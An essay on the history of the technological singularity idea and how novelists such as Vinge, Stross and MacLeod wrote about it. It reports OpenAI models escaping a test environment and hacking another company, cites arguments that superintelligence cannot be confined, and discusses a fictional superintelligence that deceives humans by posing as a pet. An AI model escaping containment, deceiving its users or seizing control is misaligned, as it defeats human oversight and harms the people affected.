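# Science fiction's answers to the technological singularity

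## What the singularity story claims

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. For decades the idea circulated mainly among mathematicians, futurists and science fiction writers. In a podcast episode released on 25 July 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said "We're now, like, in the singularity". He added that he and others used to talk about it at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that the remark came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked another company.

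Khaleej Times' *What is the AI singularity?* (2026) reports that Altman had argued a year earlier, in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", that the singularity would come gradually as AI took on more research, coding and scientific work. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who gave the word its present meaning, thought the whole transition might take a few days. The word covers both views because it refers to a set of predictions that several people put together over about forty years, and a person can accept some and reject others.

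### From Good to Kurzweil

Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser notes in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, and that machine could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

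Good thought it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he considered occasionally worth taking seriously. He mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by adding new equipment. He also addressed B. V. Bowden's more practical objection, made on British television in 1962, that nobody needs a machine with the intelligence of a man because there is an easier and more usual way of making human brains. Good agreed that a merely human-level machine would be a bad buy, but thought it "fairly probable" that at double the cost the same machine could be ultraintelligent. The doubling was a guess, and much of the later argument depends on whether the step from human-level to ultraintelligent machines would add so little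 to the cost.

I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built within the twentieth century, but none was. His guess about its design was much more accurate. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, roughly as a child does, and would need to be very good with ordinary language. Today's large language models, programs trained to predict text, are very large neural networks, and their makers refine them with reinforcement learning, which also uses rewards.

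Vinge taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had used the word "singularity" in a short magazine piece in 1983. The essay that spread it was a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He was careful to add dates: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the timing largely on the steady growth of computer power, and he counted four ways of getting there:

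- a computer that "wakes up" with superhuman intelligence;
- a large network that wakes up together with its users;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhuman;
- biological improvement of the human brain.

Vinge expected change to be rapid, based on an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection works. Humans can try out a course of action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a mind that ran such trials much faster still would leave humans about as far behind as humans have left the lower animals. He chose the word "singularity" by analogy with points in mathematics where some regularity breaks down and points in physics where the rules change. In his notes *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he added that nothing has to become infinite.

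Vinge disagreed with Good about control. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine such a machine for long. He also doubted that laws against building one would help, because every advance in automation is so advantageous that banning it only ensures someone else gets it first.

The essay matters to the history of science fiction because Vinge thought science fiction writers were the first to feel the singularity's effect. Writers who tried to extrapolate honestly from present technology kept running into "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but now it was only a few decades away. Even a story about ordinary travel between planets seemed to belong to posthumans, beings descended or built from humans but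 changed beyond ordinary human limits.

Vinge allowed that none of this might happen. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to keep it going. The world would then have very powerful machines that never woke up. In his 2010 notes for a talk called *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge kept to his original dates.

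During the 1990s, enthusiasts for overcoming human limits through technology discussed the idea on the Extropians email list, along with life extension, machine intelligence and other topics. One of the two graduate students who started the Extropy Institute, the organisation behind the list, wrote in a comment to Roots of Progress that they had started it with no money and that the list supplied ideas for Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*. The list's members were friendly to Vinge's idea but still criticised it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) described inviting 34 people to criticise the idea, including Good and several novelists. Thirteen sent comments, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed.

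The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a much larger public. He gave a keynote called "The Singularity Is Near" at Extro-5, a conference of the Extropy Institute, and published a popular book of the same title in 2005. His version was hopeful. A 2010 article in the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve quotes the book on "dumb matter" turning into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence", and describes the expectation that people might join this expansion as software.

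### Five separate claims

By then the word had several senses. The philosopher David Chalmers sorted them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished a loose sense, in which ever faster technical change has unpredictable consequences, from a strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Between the two he placed what he took to be the core meaning, Good's intelligence explosion. Even that core is a chain of predictions, and the popular story adds more. Taken apart, it contains five claims:

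- Machines will reach human-level intelligence.
- They will then improve themselves, each version designing a better one. This is recursive self-improvement.
- They will do so quickly.
- The resulting minds will be beyond human understanding.
- People may join them by uploading, which means copying a person's mind into software by scanning the brain in full detail.

Chalmers gave two arguments for expecting machines to reach human-level intelligence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and if people can simulate it closely enough, the simulation will behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. He measured intelligence purely by behaviour, which let him set aside whether such a machine would be conscious. A critic has to hold that the brain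 does something no machine can copy, or that evolution had help or extraordinary luck.

For self-improvement he relied on Good's reasoning, which he tightened. If people can build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be better than they are at building machines, and so able to build one more intelligent than itself. He allowed for things that might stop it, such as a war or a decision not to go on. But this reasoning leaves open how large each improvement will be and how long it will take. When Chalmers wrote that superintelligence would follow "soon after" machines passed the human level, he stipulated that this meant within decades. (Superintelligence here means a mind far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.)

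The claim about speed therefore needs its own support, and the best-known argument for it is arithmetical. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, who are themselves programs running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and the fourth three months. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Chalmers, who traced this argument to work by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, pointed out that physics does not allow it, but also that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits. The argument's weak point is the assumption that each doubling takes the same amount of thought as the last. If each one needs twice as much thought as the one before, every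 doubling takes two calendar years, and speed grows just as it did when humans were the designers.

Vinge cared most about how understandable future progress would be. When Hanson's critics pressed him in 1998, he reduced his view to two claims (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998). He said that superhuman intelligence looks plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. This is much milder than the image of an opaque wall. Hanson was exasperated and complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do.

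Uploading is somewhat separate from the other four. Someone could expect machines to improve themselves explosively but think nobody will ever copy a brain, or the reverse. Vinge thought uploading helped the argument by avoiding most people's reasons for calling machine intelligence impossible, since nobody has to work out how to write a mind from scratch. He said that uploading alone would yield only a human mind running faster.

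### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff and gradual path

In arguments about the speed of the singularity, a hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it within hours, days or weeks. In an example from Vinge, quoted by Gizmodo, a research group tries variations on its general theory until one experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours.

A soft takeoff is the same rise spread over years or decades, with society changing alongside it. Altman describes one in which AI takes over research and coding a piece at a time while people go on living and working.

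A gradual path is any route to machine intelligence made of many partial, costly and uneven steps, whether or not it ends in superintelligence. For example, a company might spend ten years teaching a program to settle insurance claims, then find that it has to start almost from scratch to teach it to drive. A soft takeoff may well follow a gradual path, but "soft" describes how long the takeoff lasts and assumes that machines end up far more capable than people, whereas a gradual path may stop before that point.

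In his 2005 talk notes, Vinge suggested that a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. He listed Kurzweil's book and *Accelerando* as soft takeoffs, and Greg Bear's story "Blood Music" (1983) as a hard one. He saw reasons for hope in a soft takeoff but very few in a hard one, which he compared to an avalanche or an earthquake. In the 1998 discussion he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely future, though he called the bet foolish. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of large software.

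### What it means to reject the singularity

A person can accept some of these claims and reject others, so two people can both reject the singularity and disagree about almost everything. In *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), by Brin, Broderick, Hanson and colleagues, critics who mostly liked the idea already differed in this way. Max More, a founder of the Extropy Institute, had no doubt that machines would reach human level, but he doubted that they would leap from there to superintelligence. He thought that step might take years, decades or even centuries, and he expected slow institutions and the need for other people's cooperation to hold back even a very clever machine. He forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". The philosopher Nick Bostrom was comfortable with superintelligence and very rapid progress, but he objected to the idea that nobody can predict anything beyond them,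 which he thought had become a mental block. The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned an assumption outside the five claims, that superintelligent machines would want to run everything, and pointed out that Richard Feynman never ran for President.

The novelists divide in a similar way. After writing *Accelerando*, Stross came to argue that people want machines that serve them and have little reason to build ones with wills of their own, so the humanlike artificial mind at the start of the singularity story may never be built. Ted Chiang doubts that a mind can keep designing cleverer minds, and in his fiction a digital being needs years of patient upbringing. Greg Egan has filled novels with uploaded people, but he denies that any mind would be beyond human understanding.

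## Novels that took the sudden break seriously

Vernor Vinge wrote novels as well as essays, so the "opaque wall across the future" was a problem for his own work. A novelist needs characters whose reasons a reader can follow. If superhuman minds arrive within a few decades and nobody can guess what they will want, a story set any later must either leave them out and explain why, or give them human motives, which defeats the point of having them. In *Technological Singularity*, a later revision of his 1993 essay, Vinge suggested sorting the space adventures of the early twenty-first century by how their writers handled this problem. He admitted that writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot, and two of the best were his own.

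### Vinge's two ways round the wall

In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters skip the event in stasis fields, sealed spheres inside which no time passes. A person can enter one and come out millions of years later no older. A few hundred people who were in stasis when everyone else vanished come out to an empty Earth. A 2007 essay on singularity fiction in The American Interest describes the missing population as having fled to "unknown transcendent realms", but the survivors disagree about whether humanity turned into something greater or was killed by aliens.

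Vinge still shows acceleration. The survivors entered stasis at different dates, and those who left last, shortly before the disappearance, have far more advanced equipment than the others. The reader can see progress speed up until nobody is left who could describe where it led. By Vinge's own standards this is an honest solution, since the reader only has to follow human minds, but it means that the novel never shows the singularity itself.

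In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge limits where superintelligences can go. He divides the galaxy into concentric zones with different physical limits. Earth lies in a zone where nothing can travel faster than light or think much better than a human. Further out both become possible, and in the outermost zone minds can grow into superintelligences called Powers. Human explorers working there open an ancient archive and unknowingly restart a malign Power, the Blight, which improves itself to superintelligence and kills them. This hard takeoff happens early in the book. The rest of the story can follow human characters because they flee to zones where the Blight is weaker.

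A commenter on *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, a post by Raemon on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the Powers in Vinge's galaxy mostly leave lesser species alone because they would die in the inner zones. They also think so fast that most burn out or disappear within a couple of decades. The Blight, by contrast, likes interfering with lesser minds, even to its own detriment. The commenter was unsure what moral to draw, since the real universe is not much like this one. That is a fair complaint, but Vinge had to change the laws of physics to fit human adventurers into the same galaxy as superintelligence.

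Two other readers disagreed about what sets the Blight off. One held that the decisive factor was an algorithm that nobody can stop once somebody runs it. The other replied that it could run only because the archive lay in a region that allowed enormous amounts of computation. The question matters outside the novel too, because a takeoff could happen overnight in one laboratory if the missing ingredient is a piece of software. If it is hardware, somebody has to build it first, and other people will probably notice.

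The British novelist Charles Stross wanted to write space adventures and credited *A Fire Upon the Deep* with showing how hard the singularity had made this. His *Singularity Sky* (2003) borrows from both of Vinge's solutions. A superintelligence called the Eschaton appears on Earth, removes nine tenths of the population in a day and scatters them across thousands of light-years. Its one rule is that they must not use time travel to interfere with its past, and it punishes offenders in ways such as blowing up their star. Otherwise it leaves them alone, so they can have empires and navies.

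Stross then brings a second singularity to a colony that has never had one, where the rulers have held technology at the level of the late nineteenth century. The Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, drops telephones from orbit and offers anything in exchange for information that is new to it. An exiled revolutionary gives the Festival a political tract on what a sudden singularity would do to repressive regimes, and in return receives a machine that can make almost any object. Within days nobody on the planet needs to buy anything. The government loses control, and the revolution soon becomes pointless, because people with unlimited goods do not need a new government either. Because the minds that caused the change are only passing through, Stross can show in detail what it does to peasants and secret policemen.

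### Three generations in *Accelerando*

In *Accelerando*, Stross (2005) tried to tell the event from start to finish. According to the essay in The American Interest, the idea came to him in the late 1990s, when he was writing credit card software for a British business that was growing by 30 percent a month. Close to a nervous breakdown, he went to Amsterdam for a weekend and asked himself "the classic science fictional question, what happens if this goes on?" *Asimov's Science Fiction* published the resulting nine linked stories between 2001 and 2004. The book, named after the musical instruction to speed up, follows Manfred Macx, his daughter Amber and her son Sirhan in three parts headed "Slow Takeoff", "Point of Inflexion" and "Singularity".

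Manfred makes his living by having ideas and giving them away. The people he has made rich pay for his hotel, flights and clothes, so he hardly uses money. To stay current, he needs more than a megabyte of text and several gigabytes of sound and video a day. He copes only because software agents, running on computers sewn into his jacket, filter the news and act for him through his glasses. When a mugger steals the glasses, he can barely remember his own name. Manfred is well along one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, the merging of people with their computers, and he got there by adopting a series of conveniences that each made sense at the time.

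The first artificial minds in the book are uploaded spiny lobsters, scanned one nerve cell at a time, who want to get away from humans. When they first telephone Manfred, they speak in a thick Russian accent, describe themselves as an organisation formerly known as the KGB, and ask for help to defect. They say they learned English by training a billion-node neural network on *Sesame Street* and *Teletubbies*, and they are now afraid of being sued for copyright infringement. Manfred finds them work running an automated factory in space, and the arrangement becomes a legal precedent for the rights of later uploads.

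Companies change in the same years. The divisions of a broken-up Microsoft have automated their legal departments, and they create subsidiaries, sell them and swap ownership so quickly that by the time a tax demand arrives, the company named on it no longer exists. Meanwhile, the same staff keep working on the same software in the same cubicles in Mumbai. Manfred owns a web of companies that are one another's directors and shareholders and whose rules are computer code. Stross needs no breakthrough for this, because the law already lets companies own property and sue, and a company run by software can do both at software speed.

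Amber grows up with half her thinking running on processors outside her skull. She escapes her mother through a shell company and a ship bound for Jupiter, where she founds a small kingdom. An uploaded copy of her then travels with a crew of other uploads, in a starship the size of a soft drink can, to an alien communications router about three light-years away. The network's builders are gone, but conscious financial instruments still live there, and they take the crew captive because new minds have value as currency. The crew escape by making a deal with a creature that Stross describes as a "pyramid scheme crossed with a 419 scam". A 419 scam is an email fraud that promises a fortune in return for a small advance.

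When they come home, the solar system is going the same way. Its new inhabitants are taking the planets apart to build a Matrioshka brain, nested shells of computing matter around the sun. The innermost shell runs on sunlight, and each outer one runs on the waste heat of the shell inside it. Sirhan, who lives among refugees in habitats floating in Saturn's atmosphere, explains that the refugees cannot take part in the new economy, Economics 2.0, without ceasing to be people. To trade at its speed, a person has to add software that bargains for them, and enough of this software replaces their continuous experience with a log of bids and requests. Those who refuse it lose their place to those who accept it. The refugees call the resulting posthumans the Vile Offspring.

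This is the best argument in the book. It needs only competition in which each participant makes the sensible choice, not a machine that hates people or a computer that suddenly becomes conscious. Its weak point is the assumption that nobody manages to limit the competition, since human societies do sometimes protect slow participants from fast ones, by law or by force. Stross's characters do try politics. Amber stands for election on a plan to leave the solar system, but she loses to a party that wants to stay.

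### How the book speeds up

About a decade passes between chapters, and Stross fills the gaps with news bulletins, many of which open by welcoming the reader to the new decade. He uses them to measure progress in MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a unit of computing speed. In the second decade of the century, newborn babies and new microchips each add about 10²³ MIPS a day to the world's thinking power. By the eve of the third, there are ten microprocessors for every person, and their number doubles every fourteen months. In the fourth, it doubles every twenty million seconds, which is under eight months, and the switch to seconds makes it sound even faster. The figures are not quite consistent, and Stross seems to have wanted them mainly for effect. In one sentence of the fourth decade's bulletin, he makes the machines ten thousand times as powerful as all human brains together,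 but his totals imply a hundred thousand.

Stross's fiction does include some economics. Unlike Solomonoff's series of ever shorter doublings, Stross's curve flattens in the fifth decade at about a thousand MIPS per gram of matter in the solar system, because nearly all the matter is locked inside planets. Growth resumes only when somebody starts dismantling the planets.

Nearly every page of Accelerando uses terms from law, economics, biology and computing, mostly without explanation. An essay in The American Interest compares the effect to having one's grey matter scooped out and spread over a circuit board. It argues that looking the terms up in the book's online companion would miss the point, since readers are supposed to feel as overwhelmed as Manfred does, but it concedes that the book is thin on plot. The method works best in the early stories, which take place in something like the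 reader's own world. Readers can feel left behind by a tax dodge more easily than by a cloud of computers round the sun, and the later chapters read more like an ordinary space adventure.

Stross also uses Vinge's device of keeping characters away from the decisive event. Amber and her shipmates are light-years away when a bulletin announces the "moment of maximum change". They return after it is over, and from then on the refugees watch the inner solar system from outside. *Accelerando* keeps the wall and gives it a physical cause. The refugees can see so little because far more computation goes on among the shells than any signal could carry out to an observer.

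### A forecast, a promise or a warning

In May 2026 a reader on the forum Hacker News was amazed that a passage from *Accelerando* dated from 2005. Stross, posting as cstross, replied that he had written it in 1998 for "Lobsters", the first of the stories, which became the book's opening. He added that the direction of things was already obvious then. (He put the magazine publication in 2002, but the book's own publication history gives June 2001.) He also warned readers never to believe anyone who calls the novel optimistic about technology or favourable to AI. By the end, he wrote, "our entire species is extinct", and survives only as simulations or memories held by something arguably not alive.

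The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to May 17, 2026* (2026), a newsletter that celebrates each day's advances in AI, quoted the part of Stross's comment about the late 1990s but left out the part about extinction. It concluded that the intelligence explosion "may have always been inevitable". The abstract of *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* borrows a distinction from the philosopher Karl Popper between a technological prediction, which tells people what will follow if they do a certain thing, and a prophecy, which tells them what is coming whatever they do. Stross's question in Amsterdam, what happens if this goes on, called for a prediction, but the newsletter treated his answer as a prophecy.

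The book's predictions have a mixed record. Software agents that run errands now exist, as do neural networks that learn language from huge amounts of recorded human speech and writing, but lobsters that ask for asylum do not. Stross does not think current systems are the minds he wrote about. oook.info's *August 2026 AI links* (2026) quotes a post in which he calls language models "word-association mechanisms" with no body and no way to connect their words to real things.

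Other readers have taken the book as a promise of a good future. A review on Fourmilab's *Books by Stross, Charles* describes it as the story of "the human species' transcendence". In a more careful post on LessWrong, Raemon calls the scenario more optimistic than is realistic, but recommends it as a rare worked-out picture of a slow takeoff in which many parties hold power and nobody seizes control. To avoid spoiling the plot, the post reproduces mainly the bulletins, with lines such as "Death is abolished, life is triumphant", and leaves out most of what happens to the family. This makes the book seem more hopeful than it is, because the horror is largely in the parts left out.

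Stross replied in the comments that Raemon had missed who the narrator is. The story is told by Aineko, Manfred's robot cat, which is actually a superintelligence that has found people easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet. Aineko is not benevolent, and the "survivors" of the last chapter are simulations it runs for its own reasons. Raemon conceded having either missed this or forgotten it. If Stross is right, the narrator of the cheerful bulletins is the character that came out ahead.

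A reader can still dispute his verdict on the ending. Many characters in *Accelerando* die, are copied and go on with their lives, and someone who believes that an uploaded copy continues the original person will not accept that a humanity made of copies is extinct. But even on that view, the survivors in the last chapter live only as long as a creature that deceives them allows it.

*Factorio, Accelerando, Empathizing with Empires and Moderate Takeoffs*, an earlier post from the same community, comes closer to Stross's view, though it calls the outcome "reasonably good, as things go". It retells the plot of *Accelerando* as a slow eviction. The posthumans first agree to leave Earth alone. After a few decades they carefully move its surface elsewhere so that they can use the core without destroying the inhabitants' ancestral home. A decade or two later they apologetically take the rest. The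 post concludes that even a moderate takeoff with well-meaning posthumans might displace ordinary people.

### Whether anyone can write past the wall

The literary scholar Joshua Raulerson has made the fullest study of these writers. Raulerson (2010), in *Singularities*, a doctoral thesis, argued that the singularity threatens science fiction as a form, because the genre had long worked by extending the present into the future and the singularity breaks that connection. Raulerson (2013), in *The Punchbowl and the Fishbowl*, a chapter of the later book, quotes Stross calling the singularity an "enormous turd" that Vinge left in the punchbowl of science fiction, so that nobody who wants a drink can ignore it. Raulerson finds that Stross, Cory Doctorow, Ken MacLeod and others accept Vinge's premise but not his conclusion that to write intelligibly about the singularity "you have to be there".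 They know that describing the indescribable is a paradox, but they joke about it and write anyway. Raulerson thinks this involves a real loss, because they have given up earnest stories that make checkable claims about future events, and such stories may now be possible only on a very small scale.

Pawel Frelik, reviewing an anthology of singularity stories for the Los Angeles Review of Books in 2012, was less sure that carrying a story past the singularity is enough. If nobody can extrapolate beyond the tipping point, he wrote, then "each vision becomes as good as any other", and a story that looks like the most rigorous kind of science fiction may be the least. He also noted the difficulty of making the new world both alien and comprehensible, and found that few of the stories conveyed much strangeness. An exception was Stross's "Nightfall", the chapter of *Accelerando* in which Amber's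 crew are captives of the alien network.

Frelik's objection is right about posthuman minds. Nobody can say whether Stross has the motives of the Vile Offspring wrong, and he leaves open even whether they are conscious. The objection is weaker about their surroundings. Posthumans in *Accelerando* crowd close to the sun because energy is plentiful there and signals arrive quickly, and an agent that left on a long journey would return to an economy changed beyond recognition. This is supposed to explain why they do not take over the galaxy and why humans can find refuge around dim stars. Raemon and other LessWrong readers did not believe it. They objected that one posthuman willing to send out a self-copying probe would be enough to spread through the galaxy, and one of them added that a chain of short-term contracts could make a distant star valuable even to a trader who cares only about the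 next moment. They may well be right, and if they are, Stross's refugees should not have survived. But they are arguing from evidence and incentives, which nobody could do if all visions were equally good.

The Australian novelist and critic Damien Broderick defended the subject on more traditional grounds. Broderick (2012), in *Terrible Angels*, treated the singularity as a "what if", the starting point of most science fiction, and described the change as "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia", Parousia being the Second Coming of Christ. He pictured technical progress as a series of S-shaped curves, in which each technology improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as a new one takes over. A slowdown in one technology therefore doesn't prove that progress as a whole has slowed. This assumes that a successor is always ready, which is plausible for computing given its history but not guaranteed.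 Broderick was hardly neutral, since Stross thanks him among the readers of the early drafts of *Accelerando*. But he included an anecdote that weakens his own side's case. The writer G. Harry Stine complained in 1961, and again in 1985, that science fiction was too conservative, based on projections that turned out to be wildly optimistic. When Broderick asked him about it in 1996, Stine answered that science fiction was "STILL too conservative" and did not mention the projections.

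In 2007 The American Interest raised the possibility that such fiction had predicted its own end, because writers can't keep writing about a future they can't imagine. It suggested that the growing popularity of fantasy might be a retreat from the problem. The retreat did not happen at once, and five years later Frelik began his review with a colleague's remark that the field seemed obsessed with the singularity. Stross himself has since turned to other kinds of future. In the LessWrong comments he described a far-future novel he began in 2015, with no singularity, no uploading and no way for minds like ours to build a superintelligence.

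## The charge that the singularity is a religious belief

Novels about life after the singularity assume, at least for the sake of the story, that it could happen. Other writers have been more interested in why anyone would look forward to it. Their best-known answer comes from *The Cassini Division* (1998), by the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod, whose heroine, Ellen May Ngwethu, mocks the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds".

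Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, the day when Christ will take all true believers up into the sky. *The Singularity and the Rapture* (Cole-Turner, 2012) describes the version in Hal Lindsey's best-selling books, in which the Rapture comes soon and almost without warning. In 1970, Lindsey concluded from the Bible that the last days could arrive within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. He says believers will get new bodies that never age or hurt, and will apparently be able to eat without gaining weight. Everyone else will face seven years of tribulation, including nuclear war.

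Enthusiasts describe the singularity in a similar way. They say that it will come within a generation, that those who can upload will escape illness and death, and that the old human world will end. People who draw the comparison usually mean that both beliefs come from the same wish to be rescued, but MacLeod's accusation was different and harsher.

### The posthumans of Jupiter

Ellen lives in the Solar Union, a socialist society of thirty billion people with no classes, owners or state. She serves in the Cassini Division, the Union's armed force facing Jupiter and the nearest thing it has to an elite. The Union's philosophy, the true knowledge, is much harsher than its politics. In a delighted review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*, Shalizi (1999) described it as "crass self-interest" combined with the belief that might makes right.

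The enemy are the Outwarders, space settlers who wanted to conquer the universe while others wanted to help a ruined Earth. Hanson (2000) retold their history for the Extropians email list in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*. They seized resources by force, killed many other settlers and uploaded others as slaves. They moved to Jupiter, took one of its moons apart, made millions of uploaded copies to do the dirty work and built a wormhole. They then became vast minds, each equal to a million human ones, and lost themselves in virtual reality. They also broadcast viruses that wrecked every computer and communications network on Earth, so the Solar Union has mechanical computers and no radio.

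Ellen's side is ready to wipe out the beings now on Jupiter, which is easier to contemplate because people in the Union think an upload is a machine with no inner life. Her side tries talking first, and the beings seem reasonable. When Earth asks them to stop the viruses and explain the wormhole, they do both. But a distant capitalist colony then sends ships through the wormhole to trade with Jupiter, against Earth's advice, and viruses from somewhere on the planet take them over. This gives the Division its reason to destroy every mind there. Ellen herself spends a short time as an upload and learns that uploads do have inner lives. Shalizi could not decide whether she was humanity's saviour, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both.

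MacLeod has been less troubled. In an interview, *Turbulent Years Ahead*, Winter (2014) told him that some critics thought the novel excused genocide. MacLeod answered that the Outwarders were inspired by real Extropians, some of whom were quite blatant about wanting godlike power and caring nothing for humanity. If such beings ever existed, he said, people should "do unto them before they do unto us". He thought "genocide" was an unhelpful word for this and preferred to compare it with the total war of General Sherman or Bomber Harris.

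His defence fits the first Outwarders better than the beings Ellen kills. Sullivan (2005), in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a discussion among science fiction readers, pointed out that the originals went mad and fell into Jupiter, and that the novel's posthumans are their newly sane descendants. Unless the descendants sent the later viruses, they die for what their ancestors did and for what they might do next.

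Hanson told the list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" in the novel, and he was interested to learn what their crime was. He noticed that MacLeod did not object to the Extropians' engineering. Uploading and wormholes work in the novel, and a society run entirely by markets also works, though it is culturally backward. The crime is selfishness, which leads the Outwarders into navel-gazing and makes them so grabby that others band together to kill them. Hanson compared them to the Ferengi, the greedy traders of *Star Trek*, and admitted that the stereotype had some basis, since outsiders tended to find people on the list less sexy, less cultured and more selfish than average.

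He denied only that this mattered much. He argued that small groups with a special technology have almost never decided the course of history, because large organisations depend on coalitions of people with many different values. He thought nerds would stay largely powerless even if everything they predicted came true. That now looks half right. In an article marking twenty years of *Accelerando*, the news agency AFP reported that many people think ideas such as the singularity still drive Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, both of whom are powerful. But they became powerful through companies that need investors, staff and customers, which roughly fits Hanson's argument.

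### Whether the joke is older

Extropians themselves joked that the singularity resembled the Rapture. Krüger's (2021) *"The Singularity is near!" Visions of Artificial Intelligence in Posthumanism and Transhumanism* has an epigraph from *Godling's Glossary*, which defines the singularity as "The Techno-Rapture" and then as a black hole in the Extropian worldview. Anders Sandberg, a co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, quoted the same entry on a web page for fellow enthusiasts and added that some people thought the whole idea was "just technocalyptic dreaming".

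Neither quotation shows who used the phrase first. The entry is undated, and Sandberg's page links to an article from June 1998, the year MacLeod's novel came out. But MacLeod does not seem to claim he coined the phrase. In *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb, 2012), an online discussion, a reader traced it to Ellen. Stross replied that MacLeod says he got it elsewhere. Stross couldn't remember where, and promised to ask again.

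### MacLeod's later singularities

MacLeod used the word again in *Newton's Wake* (2004), where the disaster in the characters' past is called the Hard Rapture. It begins when an American army AI that directs weapons becomes self-aware at the start of a war with Europe. Computer systems then grow explosively, and most of humanity dies or disappears into them. The resulting posthumans leave for unknown places, and by the twenty-fourth century their abandoned machines are worth stealing. The heroine, Lucinda Carlyle, belongs to a Scottish family of gangsters who control a network of wormholes. She leads a team that salvages posthuman technology and defends itself when the technology reacts.

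The people left behind in this Rapture do fairly well. They travel faster than light using what they have learned from the relics, and some have backup copies of their minds. MacLeod keeps most of the technology that believers expect but gives it to the survivors, who are still greedy and quarrelsome.

In *Learning the World* (2005), the singularity is a smaller event still. MacLeod told the science fiction magazine Locus that some civilisations in the book "flare through a singularity in about five years and then disappear", which the characters call the fast burn. The civilisations that last are those that have not been through one, including his far-future humans, who remain approximately human. He had in mind Victorian writers such as Winwood Reade, who imagined that people would become more rational and tolerant over time.

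MacLeod popularised the sceptics' favourite joke, but he had shared many of the nerds' technical expectations. In an interview with Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, ahead of the 2024 World Science Fiction Convention, he said that the science fiction writers of the 1990s "really bought into the hype" about AI, and had oversold what AI and nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual atoms, could do in the near future. He also said that he had not expected ChatGPT, and agreed that the real advances had been "slow but spectacular".

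He had not foreseen the kind of AI that arrived, either. In *Ken MacLeod*, an April 2024 interview in Locus, he called current systems "much worse" than the ones in his books because they made things up. Stross had asked one for fun facts about himself, and after a reasonable start it produced outrageous but plausible nonsense. MacLeod had never imagined that AI would fill the internet with rubbish. The systems have improved greatly since then, but neither the believers nor the mockers had thought of this side effect.

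### Running out of progress

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology campaigner, tried to explain why the singularity resembles the end of the world. *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* (Doctorow, 2007) begins with the old feeling that everything is getting worse. Doctorow's example is an Orthodox Jewish friend whose tradition forbids rabbis to overturn earlier rabbis, because each generation is further from the Garden of Eden. If things keep getting worse, they must eventually reach a lowest point, which is the apocalypse. In the Enlightenment idea of progress, each generation instead adds to what people know. That progress must also end somewhere, and Doctorow wrote that science fiction's name for its upper limit is the singularity, "the apocalypse that ends the human race in rapture and joy".

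Doctorow thought both stories were illusions. Drawing on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, he argued that people predict badly because they fill the gaps in their picture of the future with the present. This explains why fictional spaceship crews have the manners of 1966 better than it explains the views of I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, whose arguments rested on machines designing better machines and did not require progress to run out. Doctorow also described Vinge's singularity as the moment when people upload their minds, which is not one of the four routes in Vinge's essay.

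Damien Broderick replied in the comments. He was tired of MacLeod's joke and thought he had dealt with it in his 1996 book *The Spike*, where he wrote of the singularity that "Nobody expects Jesus Christ to be there." For Broderick, the idea was a metaphor drawn from the rising curve of an exponential graph, and the rest was guesswork mixed with "desperate hope and deep, archaic dreads". The passage he quoted only partly helps his case, because in it he also told readers that some of the dead might be revived if they had had their heads frozen.

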